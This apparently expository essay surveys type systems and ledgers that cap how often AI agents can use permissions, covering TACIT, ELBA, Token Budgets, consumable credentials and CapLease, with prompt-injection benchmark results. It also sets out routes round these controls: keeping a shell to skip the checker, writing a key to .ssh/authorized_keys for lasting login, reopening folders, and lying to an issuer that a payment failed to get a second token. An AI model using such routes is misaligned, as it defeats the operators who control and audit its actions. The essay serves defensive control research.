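The Rust compiler rejects the second line with the error "use of moved value" because the first call took ownership of the token.

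The rule for branches gives all of Δ to both branches, because any given run reaches only one of them. For example, a program might pay the invoice if a clerk has approved it and cancel the token otherwise. The checker can't just count how often the word `token` appears, because it appears twice in that program even though each run uses the token only once.

A program could also try to spend the token twice by wrapping the payment in a function, `go`, that takes no input and runs `pay(token)`. If `go` were reusable, the agent could call it twice without mentioning the token again. The type system prevents this by allowing a value into Γ, where it can be reused, only if the program built it without using anything from Δ. Since `go` contains a token, it must be in Δ, and the agent can call it only once. Similarly, the body of a loop can't spend a token from outside the loop, because the body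 may run many times.

### Permissions for exactly *n* uses

If the company wants its agent to pay three instalments, the issuer could create three tokens or use a graded type, which attaches a number of uses to a value. The idea goes back to bounded linear logic, which Girard, Scedrov and Scott published in 1992. *Same Coeffect, Different Base* (Liepelt, Marshall and Orchard, 2026) writes □₂A for the type of a value that a program can use twice.

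The checker then adds the uses when two parts of a program use the same value, and multiplies them when one use sits inside another. In Bagrel's example, functions *f* and *g* each use their argument twice, so *f*(*g*(*x*)) uses *x* four times. The program that pays the invoice twice needs 1 + 1 = 2 uses of the token, so the checker rejects it if the token's grade is 1. The experimental language Granule works this way. In the examples in *Replicate, Reuse, Repeat* (2022), a function that drops its input has to declare 0 uses, and one that copies it declares 2.

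*Functional Ownership through Fractional Uniqueness* (2023) describes grades that are exact counts, upper bounds or ranges. A range from 0 to 1 makes a value affine, meaning it can be used at most once. An upper bound is the natural choice for limiting an agent, because an exact count of three would force the agent to pay a third instalment even if the supplier had gone bankrupt after the second.

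Graded languages come in two styles. Granule adds grades on top of linear types, whereas Linear Haskell and Idris 2 put a grade on every variable and treat "once" as one possible grade. Liepelt and colleagues prove that programs in the core of either style can be translated into the other in a way that preserves their types, grades and behaviour, although data structures such as pairs need extra machinery on the linear side. An issuer could therefore express the same limits in either style. Some type systems limit something other than the number of uses. The Scala-based one in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) limits how long a program can keep a capability.

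### Why the check is enough

The checker examines only a program's text, but the company cares about what happens when the program runs. A soundness theorem connects the two. For single-use tokens, the theorem is that if a program passes the check with certain tokens in Δ, no run of it spends any of those tokens twice.

The standard proof treats a run as a series of small steps and keeps a list of the tokens the program hasn't yet spent. We want to show that, after every step, the rest of the program would still pass the check with the unspent tokens as its Δ. Type theorists call this preservation. It holds at the start because the program passed the check, but two kinds of step could break it.

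The first possibility is a function call, which replaces the function's parameter with the actual argument. If the argument contains a token, this could duplicate the token wherever the body uses the parameter more than once. But a parameter that can hold a token belongs in Δ, so no path through the body uses it twice or ends up with two copies of the token. A parameter in Γ may appear many times, but only values without tokens can replace it. Garg and colleagues prove the logical counterpart of this step. If the single-use assumptions Δ prove A, and A together with Δ′ proves C, then Δ and Δ′ together prove C, without a second copy of any single-use assumption. Where A is reusable, their theorem requires a proof of A that uses no single-use assumptions.

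A payment is the other delicate step. When the program runs `pay(token)`, the call turns into a receipt and the token comes off the list:

$$\text{if}\quad \Gamma;\,\Delta,k \vdash p : A \quad\text{and}\quad p \xrightarrow{\ \text{spend } k\ } p' ,\quad\text{then}\quad \Gamma;\Delta\vdash p' : A$$

The rest of the program had to pass the check with its own share of Δ, which didn't include the token *k*, so it still passes now that *k* is gone. A program that uses a token missing from its Δ fails the check, so no later step can use *k* again. The same argument applies to every other token.

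Proofs of type safety usually also establish progress, which means that a program that passes the check never gets stuck halfway. Bagrel used the proof assistant Coq to prove both preservation and progress for a language whose linear types make a program write to certain memory locations exactly once. The limit on spending needs only preservation, because a stuck program spends nothing further. "Exactly once" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. Linear types prevent the agent from paying twice, but its program can still loop forever or crash before it reaches the payment.

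The same kind of argument works for whole policies. Garg and colleagues model a university where each student holds a single-use certificate stating how many more credits they may take. Registering for a course uses up the certificate and produces a new one with fewer credits. They prove by induction on the number of registrations that a student's remaining and registered credits always add up to the same total, so no sequence of registrations can exceed the limit.

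### What the proof takes for granted

The theorem is about a formal definition of the language, but a computer runs the compiler's output. A bug in the compiler could produce a program that uses a token twice even though its source code never does. Proofs that cover the compiled program exist for some systems, but they take a lot of work.

Many languages also include deliberate ways around the checker. In Rust, code inside a block marked `unsafe` can copy the raw bytes of any value, including a token. A team can ban such blocks from its own code, as Sajjad Khan's *Token Budgets* does for its Rust library, but the ban doesn't extend to packages that other people wrote. According to the paper, a typical agent project in Rust depends on more than a hundred such packages, and any of them could forge a budget.

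A ban on copying tokens doesn't limit an agent whose code can call the function that makes new ones. The usual solution is to hide that function inside a single module, which then acts as the issuer. *L3M* (2026) describes a runtime for agents that extend themselves, in which only the module that defines a type of token can construct one. In Khan's library, code must hold a special minting value before it can create a budget, and a short list names the files that may do so. Somebody still has to read that list and decide whether to trust the code on it, but the list is far shorter than the whole program.

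The type system enforces single use only for operations that the programmer has defined as consuming the token. Rust, like Austral, also lets a function borrow a value without consuming it, which is useful for checking the amount on a token before paying. But if a programmer mistakenly wrote `pay` so that it only borrowed the token, the compiler would accept repeated payments with the same token, because the code would break none of the language's rules.

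The proof also treats each step as indivisible. Garg and colleagues describe how registration can fail if it isn't. Suppose the system takes a student's credit certificate and the course's seat certificate before checking whether the student has a free time slot. If the student has none, both certificates are gone, so the student can't register for anything else and nobody can join the course. This failure doesn't give anyone extra power, but it could stop an agent's work.

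The type system enforces single use only within one program. When a token is sent over a network as data, the receiving computer has no evidence that the sender's compiler checked anything, so something else has to track whether the token has been used.

### A test with real budgets

*Token Budgets* is the most thorough attempt so far to find out what these types do for AI agents in practice. It looks at what agents spend on calls to language models, which providers price by the token (here meaning a fragment of text). Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects for reports from 2023 to 2026 and catalogued 63 incidents. Another 47 entries record related problems, such as requests for spending limits that a framework lacked. One user lost about $2,150, and another spent $235 in four days on Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Khan found no case in which developers had fixed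 the fault before it cost at least one user money.

Khan picked these projects partly because they had reported such trouble, so the catalogue shows that overspending recurs, not how common it is. A second person independently classified the entries and mostly agreed with Khan on their types (Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.84), but agreed much less on their causes (0.44). The most common cause in the catalogue is an agent repeatedly retrying a failed step. Eleven entries involve an agent that delegates work to several others at once, and types are useful in these cases.

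In the Rust library, calling `spend` on an affine budget consumes it and returns a smaller one, while `split` consumes it and returns two smaller ones. A budget is therefore more like a gift card than the invoice token is. The agent can use it for many purchases, but each purchase replaces the card with one that has a lower balance. Ordinary arithmetic subtracts each amount and checks the balance as the program runs, and the types prevent the program from bypassing that check with a copied or outdated budget.

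Khan chose affine over linear types so that an agent could leave money unspent. With linear types, the programmer would have to dispose of the leftover budget explicitly at every point where the program might stop early. The choice was also practical because Rust has affine types but not linear ones. The blockchain language Move enforces the stricter linear rule, but it needs its own virtual machine to do so.

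The main experiment imitates a common delegation bug. Three agents run at the same time on a shared budget. In the careless version, each agent checks the balance, calls the model, and records its spending after the answer comes back. All three check the balance before any has recorded its spending, so all three go ahead. Khan compared this version with three stricter designs and tested one of those at two budget sizes. Amounts are in hundred-thousandths of a dollar.

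| Version | Budget | Agents allowed to proceed | Average spent | Runs that overspent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, careless | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, with a lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, affine budget split three ways | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, affine budget split three ways | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, shared budget with a lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

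(A lock makes each agent wait its turn to check the balance and reserve money.)

The zeros for Rust are weaker evidence than they look. With a budget of 60, each agent's share was 20, which was less than the estimated cost of a call, so the library blocked all of them from starting. With a budget of 100, the three calls cost 69 in total, so even the careless version would have stayed within the limit. The locked Rust version used a much shorter prompt that cost 1 per call, so it couldn't have overspent either. Khan also set the model to give nearly identical answers each time, so thirty runs provide little more evidence than one.

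Programs that the compiler rejected provide much better evidence for the types. Khan translated the careless pattern into Rust in three ways, and the compiler rejected all of them: giving the same budget to two agents, cloning it, and using the original after splitting it. In Python, a programmer can avoid the bug by adding a lock, but one who leaves it out gets no warning before the bill arrives. In Rust, a programmer who uses the library as intended can't make that mistake without getting a compiler error.

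The types made no difference for a single agent. A four-line Python counter with the same cost estimates also overspent in none of its 30 runs. This is expected, because a lone agent that makes one call at a time has no concurrent calls that could race. The result suggests that a company with one invoice agent should get the counter right before it considers rewriting its code in Rust.

Both the counter and the library depend on estimates, because nobody knows what a model call will cost until it finishes. The library reserves a cautious amount beforehand, by default four to six times the actual cost, and returns the surplus afterwards. In Khan's example, a company that spends $500 a day would have to set aside $3,000. Closer estimates are possible, but they delay each call by one or two seconds. Estimates are needed for any permission whose cost is known only afterwards, but not for a $500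 invoice, whose price is known in advance.

The library also relies on the provider's report of what each call cost. When Khan simulated a provider that reported half the true cost, 666 of 1,000 sessions went over budget, and when it reported a fifth, all of them did. Every program in the simulation still obeyed the type rules, which kept the accounts consistent even though the reported costs were wrong.

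None of the 21 projects is written in Rust, and most of the incidents came from Python frameworks, where programmers would have to rely on runtime checks instead. Khan also says the library protects against mistakes, not adversaries. Code that can access the minting function can give itself a new budget, and code that contacts the model provider directly bypasses the budget. An agent that writes and runs its own Python could contact the provider directly in a few lines, unless every program it writes has to go through the checker.

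## Agents that can act only through type-checked code

At least two research groups have built systems in which agents can act only through type-checked code. An ordinary agent acts by sending tool calls, such as a request to read a file, usually one at a time. In these systems, the agent instead writes a short program, which a compiler checks before it runs. If the check fails, nothing has happened in the outside world, and the agent gets the error message and can try again. If the check succeeds, the program runs and the agent sees its output.

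A user can easily give an agent a way around the type checker without meaning to. TACIT, the first of the two systems, connects to existing coding agents as a tool server, and those agents come with their own tools for running shell commands and editing files. An agent that keeps its shell can use it to bypass the type checker. lampepfl's *TACIT*, the project's GitHub page, recommends turning the agent's own tools off.

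### How TACIT tracks capabilities

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Agents With Tracked Capabilities*, present TACIT as a harness for agents that write programs in Scala 3. (The same paper circulates as *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*.) It relies on Scala's capture checker, which adds to each type a list of the capabilities that a value of that type might use. This list is the capture set. If `f` is a capability for a file, a function that writes some text to `f` has the type

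```
String ->{f} Unit
```

which means that it takes text, returns no result, and may use `f` along the way. A function that only turns text into capitals has the type `String -> String`, with an empty capture set. Such a function is pure, meaning that it computes a result and affects nothing else. The compiler works out most capture sets by itself. It errs on the side of caution, so a set may list a capability that the function never uses, but it never leaves out one that the function does use.

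To work with files, the agent calls `requestFileSystem` with the name of a folder and a block of code. The library creates a capability for that folder, passes it to the block, and cancels it when the block ends. An agent might try to keep the access by returning a function that reads the file later:

```
val later = requestFileSystem("/invoices") {
  () => access("march.txt").read()
}
```

The compiler rejects this because the result of the block needs a type that makes sense outside the block, and the returned function's capture set contains the folder capability, which doesn't exist there. The same rule covers file handles, because the type of each handle lists the capability it came from. During the experiments, one agent tried to return a list of file handles from a block, and the compiler rejected the code. The library enforces other limits while the program runs. It checks that each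 path lies inside the requested folder, and it treats commands and network hosts in a similar way.

The library returns the contents of secret files in a wrapper called `Classified`, and the agent can work on them only by giving the wrapper a pure function. A function that trims or counts the text is allowed, but one that prints the text or copies it to another file has a non-empty capture set, so the program doesn't compile. The result is also wrapped. If the agent prints it, the agent sees asterisks, while the user's terminal shows the text. For tasks that require reading the text, such as summarising a contract, the program can send the wrapped text to a second language model that the user trusts and get back a wrapped summary.

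Full Scala has features that would defeat these protections. A type cast, for example, can give a value a new type that omits its capture set. TACIT therefore restricts agents to a subset of the language, called safe mode, that bans unchecked casts, run-time reflection and a few other features that could bypass the checks. Safe mode also stops agent code from using global functions unless the compiler or a library author has approved them. In March 2026 lampepfl stated that TACIT was still enforcing this subset with a tool that searches the agent's code for forbidden patterns, which is probably easier to evade than a compiler's checks. Glama's *TACIT*, a later copy of the project's page, lists the compiler's own safe mode as on by default.

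### Trusted and untrusted parts

The guarantees depend on the Scala compiler, TACIT's library, the runtime that executes the checked code, and the second language model if there is one. Odersky and colleagues trust nothing else, and they assume that the model driving the agent might be fully cooperating with an attacker, or misaligned and acting on its own. These assumptions fit a power-seeking agent better than the usual focus on planted instructions does, but the harm that Odersky and colleagues want to prevent is leaking secrets.

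The type checker's guarantees exclude side channels such as timing. They also don't cover what other programs do when the agent runs them, such as a build tool, so Odersky and colleagues recommend limiting the agent to a short list of safe commands and running the whole system in a sandbox.

The wrapper protects secrets from leaking, but Glama warns that an agent can still wrap any text and write it over a classified file. One such file is `.ssh/authorized_keys`, which lists the keys that can log in to the machine. If the operator's settings let the agent reach this file, one well-typed write could give it a login it can keep using. An operator can forbid such writes, but the default setting allows them.

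### What the experiments found

To test for leaks, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a small software project with a folder of passwords, keys and confidential documents. They ran 131 trials per model, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5. In 120 trials, the agent had one of 12 ordinary tasks and met one of 10 planted attacks. In the other 11, the user asked for the secrets outright or posed as somebody entitled to them. With the wrapper on, no secret reached either model's output. With it off, 98.5% of trials were free of leaks for Sonnet and 91.6% for MiniMax. Most leaks came from the 11 malicious requests, of which two succeeded against Sonnet and eight against MiniMax.

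If the type system works, it should produce a perfect score however many trials there are. The result mainly shows that neither the models nor the attacks hit a bug, and 131 trials are too few to search for one thoroughly. The underlying type system has machine-checked soundness proofs, which are better evidence, but Odersky and colleagues say that a further argument is still needed to establish that safe mode provides the promised guarantees.

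The agents still completed most ordinary tasks with the wrapper. Sonnet completed 99.2% with it and 83.3% without it, and MiniMax completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without it. Odersky and colleagues suspect that Sonnet's lower score without the wrapper is partly an artifact, because in those runs Sonnet often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an attack.

Odersky and colleagues also ran AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection tests, in four settings with two models. In 1,926 trials, one attack succeeded, and only in a loose sense, because the agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews in which the attacker had recommended another. They describe the share of tasks completed as comparable to that of CaMeL, an earlier system that tracks untrusted data while a program runs. That description is generous for some of the tests, such as the office tasks, where the model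 o4-mini-high completed 53% with TACIT and 81% with CaMeL. On travel tasks, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 64% with TACIT and 1% with CaMeL.

A separate experiment asked whether writing typed programs makes agents worse at their jobs. The benchmark τ²-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, and the scores are averages over ten runs of each task:

| Model | Airline, ordinary tools | Airline, TACIT | Retail, ordinary tools | Retail, TACIT |
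|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, MiniMax fixed 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tools, a difference of five bugs. The small gains in customer service may come from the compiler's error messages and from clearly structured results.

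These scores show that models can write the required code, but they don't measure how well agents cope with less access. The function that cancels an airline booking takes only a booking number, so the agent could do the same things under both conditions.

Type errors take agents little time to fix. In the customer-service tests, between 0.32% and 7.93% of the agents' code snippets needed a retry, depending on the model and the setting, and those that did usually compiled after one or two more attempts. This matters because such type systems have a bad reputation among human programmers. In a mailing-list discussion of the paper, opened by Karp (2026, *Scala 3 capabilities*), Miller wrote that all formal methods for this kind of security are terrible to use, and that type systems have been the least painful so far. Miller was hopeful about the paper but hadn't yet judged how far this criticism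 applied to it. With TACIT, the model writes most of the typed code, but people still have to write the trusted library, about 1,000 lines long, and check the interface for each new area of work.

### Language-based agent control

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, also type-check the program around the agent. In their system, ELBA, the whole application is a Haskell program, and a call to the agent looks like any other function call. The developer states the type of result the call must produce, and that type is the policy. If the type is `Int`, the agent must write a program that computes a whole number and does nothing else, because Haskell gives a different type to any program that accesses files or the network. If a user tells this agent to delete every file on the server, the result is a type error.

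For agents that need to act, the developer defines custom types. One of Zhou and colleagues' agents compiles bibliographies from DBLP, a database of computer-science papers. The function that writes an entry to the bibliography accepts only values of the type `Trusted Bib`, and the agent can get such a value only by calling the function that fetches it from DBLP. In 100 tasks, none of ELBA's 925 citations were false, while 19 of the 1,002 citations from an ordinary agent with web search were.

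Zhou and colleagues prove that any guarantee the host language makes about all well-typed programs still holds when those programs contain calls to an agent. The proof replaces each agent call with an ordinary function that queries the model, type-checks the answer, and runs it if it passes. Because the agent's program may call further agents, the proof uses induction, starting with calls that allow no further nesting. The final program makes the same tool calls as the original but contains no agent calls, so the language's guarantee applies to it.

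The theorem is useful for single-use permissions because it doesn't depend on which guarantee the language offers. If the host language enforced single use, the guarantee should extend to an agent and all its sub-agents, as long as handing a token to a sub-agent counted as using it. ELBA doesn't enforce single use yet, but Zhou and colleagues mention linear types and "one-shot authorizations" as possible extensions.

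ELBA enforces some policies only at run time. It uses an existing Haskell library, LIO, to track which sources have influenced a computation. It then lowers the agent's privileges to match the least trusted source the agent has read. In one example, a program that has read a page from an unknown website gets an error when it tries to write to the user.

Zhou and colleagues tested these policies on AgentDojo's tasks for the messaging service Slack, which pair 21 tasks with five attacks. The models resisted every standard attack even without the policies, so Zhou and colleagues simulated a worst case. Whenever a sub-agent read a planted instruction, they replaced its entire prompt with the data containing the attack, so that it carried out the attacker's request directly. They ran all 105 pairs seven times per model:

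| Model | Attacks resisted, no policy | Attacks resisted, with policy | Tasks completed, no policy | Tasks completed, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.8% | 100% | 71.2% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.6% | 100% | 75.8% | 42.4% |
| GPT 5.4 | 84.5% | 100% | 75.9% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.5% | 100% | 67.2% | 40.0% |

(The benchmark wrongly counted 29 runs as successful attacks. Zhou and colleagues reviewed each of them and found no violation.)

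The policies stopped every attack, but they also blocked legitimate work, and the share of completed tasks fell by 23 to 33 percentage points. The types themselves rarely caused failures, since only seven of 2,688 runs in the standard tests failed because the agent couldn't produce a well-typed program. ELBA's results are a better guide than TACIT's customer-service scores to how much legitimate work single-use permissions might block, because ELBA's policies took actions away from the agent. The amount would depend on how well the issuer predicts what the agent will need.

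### Limiting lifetime and limiting uses

TACIT limits how long a capability lasts and where it can go, but not how many times it can be used. Inside one `requestFileSystem` block, a program can overwrite every file in the folder a thousand times, and the compiler will accept it. ELBA's file capabilities are also reusable. A program can narrow one from a folder to a single file, but reading the file doesn't use up the capability. ELBA does take privileges away as an agent works, but this depends on what data the agent has read, not on how many times it has acted.

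The invoice agent would have no trouble paying twice. For AgentDojo's banking tasks, Odersky and colleagues gave the agent this function:

```
def sendMoney(recipient: String, amount: Double,
  subject: String, date: String): MessageResult
```

It doesn't ask for a token of any kind. An agent that can call it once can call it again on the next line.

Short-lived capabilities would limit an agent's total access if the agent couldn't renew them. Odersky and colleagues point out that a capability granted in one turn of a conversation is no longer valid in the next, but the agent can apparently just open the same folder again. `requestFileSystem` requires only a capability for input and output, which TACIT makes available at the top level of every session. Odersky and colleagues don't discuss reopening, so this is an inference from their published interface, which includes nothing that counts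 requests or refuses repeated ones. The operator can restrict which folders, commands and hosts the agent can access, as Glama describes, but these restrictions don't limit how often the agent can request access.

The agent effectively has standing permission to open the folder. The short lifetime still helps prevent mistakes, because later code can't use a forgotten file handle. But it does little to restrain the agent over time, since the agent can request access again. ATC, a newer coding agent built on TACIT, denies access by default and offers temporary and per-session grants. That gives someone a chance to refuse, although a per-session grant still limits the duration of access rather than the number of uses.

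Some typed systems for agents count steps rather than uses of an authority. Liu (2026) proves in *λ_A* that an agent whose main loop allows *n* steps stops after at most *n* steps, so it costs at most *n* times as much as its most expensive call. An invoice agent limited to 20 steps could still make 20 payments.

### Making access consumable

Scala already has a type rule that could make TACIT's capabilities single-use. Scala's *Separation Checking* describes an experimental extension that lets a function mark a parameter with the word `consume`. After the call, the compiler rejects any further use of what the program passed in, much as Rust's does. A payment function could begin like this (the example is an illustration and not part of TACIT):

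```
def pay(consume token: InvoiceToken^): Receipt
```

Scala's documentation calls this linear access, though strictly speaking it is affine.

TACIT would need other changes before this rule could help. The compiler exempts "shared" capabilities from the rule, and lampepfl tells anyone who extends the library to make every new capability shared. Payment tokens would have to be exclusive capabilities, Scala's other class, which the rule covers.

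TACIT would also need to issue capabilities more strictly. Agent code already can't construct capabilities itself and can get them only by calling the request functions. These functions currently grant any request within the operator's limits. They would instead have to check which acts the principal has approved and how many times each may be performed.

Single use is harder to enforce across the many programs that make up an agent's work. TACIT compiles each snippet as the agent submits it, can run each one in a fresh environment, and lets an agent keep up to 100 sessions open. Scala's documentation explains what happens when one piece of code uses a token twice, but not what happens when one snippet uses a token and another session tries to use it later. To catch the second use, the trusted library would have to record which tokens agents have used. Odersky and colleagues call the library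 the natural place for run-time checks such as rate limits, but leave them to future work.

With such a record, the library could refuse a second payment even if the compiler had missed it. The type rule would still be useful, because the compiler rejects a double-paying program before any money moves, whereas the record stops it only after the first payment. The record has to survive crashes and cover every machine that accepts the token.

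## Enforcing single use across machines and repeated requests

Once a token leaves the program that the compiler checked, anyone who receives it can copy it, so some machine has to store a record of which tokens agents have already used. Every machine has to check that record before it accepts a token.

It is less obvious what that machine should record, and when. A company can record every used token correctly and still pay the same invoice twice.

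### Consumable credentials and ratifiers

Bowers, Bauer and colleagues took up the problem in *Consumable Credentials in Logic-Based Access-Control Systems* in 2007, while they were fitting out a university building so that people could open office doors with smartphones. The phone sent the door's computer a set of digitally signed statements and a formal proof that together they gave the person permission to enter. Alice could sign a statement that let Bob into her office, but she couldn't limit him to one visit, because he could attach the same statement to a new proof every day.

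Their remedy is a consumable credential, a signed statement that names a ratifier. The ratifier is an online server that must consent to each use of the credential and keeps count. In their example, Alice is out of town, and Bob, a graduate student, needs to borrow a book from her office:

1. Alice signs a credential that lets Bob open the door and names her ratifier.
2. Bob asks the door to open. Its computer replies with the statement that Bob must prove, which includes a nonce, a number that it uses only once.
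3. Bob's phone signs a request containing the nonce, then builds a proof from this request and Alice's credential.
4. The phone sends the proof to the ratifier. If Bob hasn't used the credential before, the ratifier records the use and signs its consent.
5. The phone sends everything to the door's computer, which checks the signatures and the proof and opens the door.

The proof keeps reusable and single-use assumptions in separate zones, as in linear logic. The door's computer accepts Alice's credential into the single-use zone only if the ratifier's consent comes with it. That consent covers the credential, the whole proof and the statement with the nonce. If it covered only the credential, Bob could keep the credential and the consent and reuse them in tomorrow's proof without asking the ratifier again.

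Bowers and colleagues considered two other moments for using up the credential. One was when the door's computer checks the proof, but then the same proof might be valid at noon and invalid a minute later, and nobody could tell which by examining it. The other was as soon as the phone tries the credential in a proof. But a phone finds a proof by trying many combinations, most of which fail, so the search would use up most of Bob's credentials without opening any doors. Ratification happens after the phone has a complete proof and before the door's computer checks it. AI agents also consider many plans and abandon most of them, so an agent that lost a token each time it considered a payment would soon run out.

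Ratification has to satisfy two conditions. Bounded Use limits how often a credential appears across all the proofs in the system. If a credential δ allows #δ uses, and Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on are the single-use assumptions in each proof, then

$$\sum_i \big(\text{copies of }\delta\text{ in }\Delta_i\big)\;\le\;\#\delta$$

When a proof needs several consumable credentials, the ratifiers must act atomically, meaning that either every ratifier records a use and the proof succeeds, or none of them records anything. This prevents losses like the one in the course-registration example, where a failed request used up a student's certificates.

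Ratifiers on separate machines achieve this with a contract-signing protocol, which ensures that either every honest party gets a contract with all the signatures or nobody does. In the protocol that Bowers and colleagues chose, a trusted third party steps in if a ratifier fails or misbehaves. They warn against giving that role to whoever is requesting access, because the requester could abuse it to get unlimited uses of a credential. So in a system for AI agents, no agent should act as the trusted third party for its own tokens.

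With *n* ratifiers, the protocol takes on the order of *n*³ messages in *n*² rounds, and each message carries a cryptographic proof. In tests with two to five ratifiers, each on its own 2.8 GHz Pentium 4, ratification took less than two seconds. Contract signing took most of that time, since a ratifier needed only about 50 milliseconds to check a proof with ten credentials and another 45 to check the certificates. The office door and the $500 invoice each need only one ratifier, so they require no coordination between ratifiers.

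Atomicity doesn't extend to the physical world. If the lock jams after ratification, Bob has used up the credential but still can't get in. Bowers and colleagues compare this to a rained-out baseball game, where ticket holders expect a refund through some channel outside the system.

### A single central record

A company that controls all the machines involved can use a simpler method, which is to keep every use-once certificate in one database. *A Proof-Carrying File System with Revocable and Use-Once Certificates* describes a Linux file system that Morgenstern, Garg and Pfenning built this way in 2011. Users can read the database and add certificates they have signed, but only the file system's access monitor can mark a certificate as used.

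When a program asks for a file, the monitor locks the database and checks that nobody has revoked the certificates behind the request and that the use-once certificates are all unused. It then marks the use-once certificates as used, saves the change and grants access. If the monitor granted access first and crashed before marking a certificate, the program could use that certificate again. In the order that Morgenstern and colleagues chose, a badly timed crash instead leaves the certificate marked as used and the program without access. An administrator can find such cases in the logs and restore the certificate. This is the safer way to fail if the aim is to limit an agent, but the power to restore certificates also lets the administrator renew permissions.

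Looking up a file's basic details took 2.6 milliseconds without use-once certificates and 156 milliseconds with one, because the monitor had to write to the database. Each further certificate added about a millisecond, and a request that depended on 100 took 279 milliseconds. A certificate can cause the long delay only once, since nobody can use it again. Morgenstern and colleagues considered distributed ratifiers slow in practice and unnecessary for a centralised system like theirs.

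### One approval, two tokens

Suppose the company keeps such a database, and its agent pays the $500 invoice. The bank transfers the money, but its reply is lost in the network. The agent can't distinguish this from a payment that never went through, so it asks the issuer for another token. The issuer's records show only that the first token was used, so it creates a second one, and the bank pays again. The supplier has now received $1,000 for a $500 invoice, even though the agent used each token only once.

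Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, call this semantic replay. The system acts on one approval more often than the approval allows, even though no agent reuses a token. To measure how often agents ask again, they ran three families of models on 282 high-risk actions, such as payments, messages and changes to credentials. In every run, something left the outcome of the action unclear. Agents made an equivalent request again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs:

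| Source of uncertainty | Equivalent repeat requests |
|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58.0% |
| Timeout | 46.0% |
| Ambiguous result | 31.0% |
| Delegation or restart | 24.0% |

The rates for the three model families ranged from 36% to 44%. They show that agents commonly retry after an unclear outcome, which is often right, because a supplier whose payment failed still needs the money. The rates don't measure how often agents would pay twice in ordinary use, since every run included a problem of this kind.

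Xu and colleagues include both innocent retries and attacks, but they don't study agents that seek power. By inference, such an agent could exploit the same gap very easily by telling the issuer that the first payment had failed. An issuer that tracks only tokens would have no record showing otherwise.

### What the ledger has to remember

CapLease, the system that Xu and colleagues propose, keeps a ledger of approvals as well as tokens. It represents an approval as

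$$\alpha=(\sigma,\,e_u,\,b),\qquad \sigma=(P_u,\,h_c,\,h_a,\,R)$$

The first part, σ, identifies the action using the principal, cryptographic fingerprints of the operation and its arguments, and the resource affected. The second, *e*ᵤ, identifies the occasion on which the principal confirmed the action. The third, *b*, is the number of times the action may happen, which is one for the invoice.

The confirmation lets the ledger distinguish a retry from a new payment. If the company owes the same supplier $500 in March and again in April, the two actions may look identical, but the finance clerk confirms each payment separately, so there are two approvals. If the agent requests the March payment again, the confirmation and approval are the same as before. This works only if repeating a confirmation prompt always produces the same identifier; otherwise, a clerk who clicked twice would approve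 two payments.

In CapLease, σ excludes details that are likely to change when an agent retries, such as the session, the task and the program that carries out the action. These details restrict where an agent can use the approval, but changing them doesn't create a new approval. If it did, an agent could get a second payment by restarting.

Each permitted use moves through three states:

$$\text{Issued}\;\longrightarrow\;\text{Prepared}\;\longrightarrow\;\text{Committed}$$

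When the agent first requests the payment, the ledger creates a record with one issued use. If the agent asks again with the same action and confirmation, the ledger returns the existing record. Before anything goes to the bank, the ledger moves the use from issued to prepared in one indivisible step, so if eight copies of the agent try this at the same moment, only one succeeds. The ledger computes a key for that use, and the agent's software sends the key to the bank with the payment. When the bank returns a receipt with the same key, the ledger marks the use as committed.

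If the receipt is lost, the use remains prepared. The ledger doesn't show whether the bank paid, so it never returns the use to the issued state. The way to recover is to send the same payment again with the same key. A bank that tracks keys recognises the repeat and returns the earlier result without moving any money. Engineers call such a service idempotent.

The principal can revoke a use only while it is still issued. Delegating an approval to a sub-agent doesn't create extra uses, because the sub-agent's share comes out of the agent's own budget. The sub-agent also can't change the approved action.

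Together, these rules give a chain of limits for each approval:

$$N_{\text{effect}}\;\le\;N_{\text{admit}}\;\le\;N_{\text{issue}}\;\le\;b$$

The ledger issues at most *b* uses, because it keeps only one record for each action and confirmation. Each admission consumes a different issued use, because a use can move from issued to prepared only once. Each admitted use produces at most one effect, because every retry has the same key and the bank acts on a key only once. For the invoice, the numbers of issued uses, admissions and effects are therefore each at most 1.

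The limits on issues and admissions assume that the ledger recognises equivalent requests, that its information about tools is correct, and that nobody can forge a principal or a confirmation. They also assume that the ledger handles updates in a single order and never returns to an earlier state. A company could easily break this last assumption by accident, because an administrator who restores yesterday's backup also restores any permissions that have been used since. An agent that can restore backups could do this on purpose.

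The limit on effects also requires the bank to honour the key. An "effect" here is an action taken by the service the agent calls, so the chain limits how many times the bank pays, but not what the supplier does afterwards.

### A custodian that holds the secret

Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, consider it dangerous for an agent to hold a password or key at all. They cite an audit that found that 520 of 17,022 agent skills (add-on packages that extend what an agent can do) leaked credentials. In their protocol, SUDP, the agent requests an operation, an authorizer (usually a person with a phone or similar device) approves it, and a custodian outside the agent's reach holds the secret and carries out the operation.

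The agent writes its call in the usual way, except that it puts a reference where the secret would go. The custodian draws up an exact description *o* of the operation and adds a random number *r*, which it will accept only once and only for a few minutes. The authorizer's device displays *o*. If the person approves, the device signs

$$\beta = H(\text{label}\,\|\,r\,\|\,H(o))$$

where *H* is a cryptographic hash function, which turns data into a short fingerprint, and ‖ joins pieces of data together. If anyone changes the payee or the amount after the approval, the fingerprint changes and the signature no longer matches. The custodian crosses *r* off its list even if a later check fails. It then makes the call itself and gives the agent only the result.

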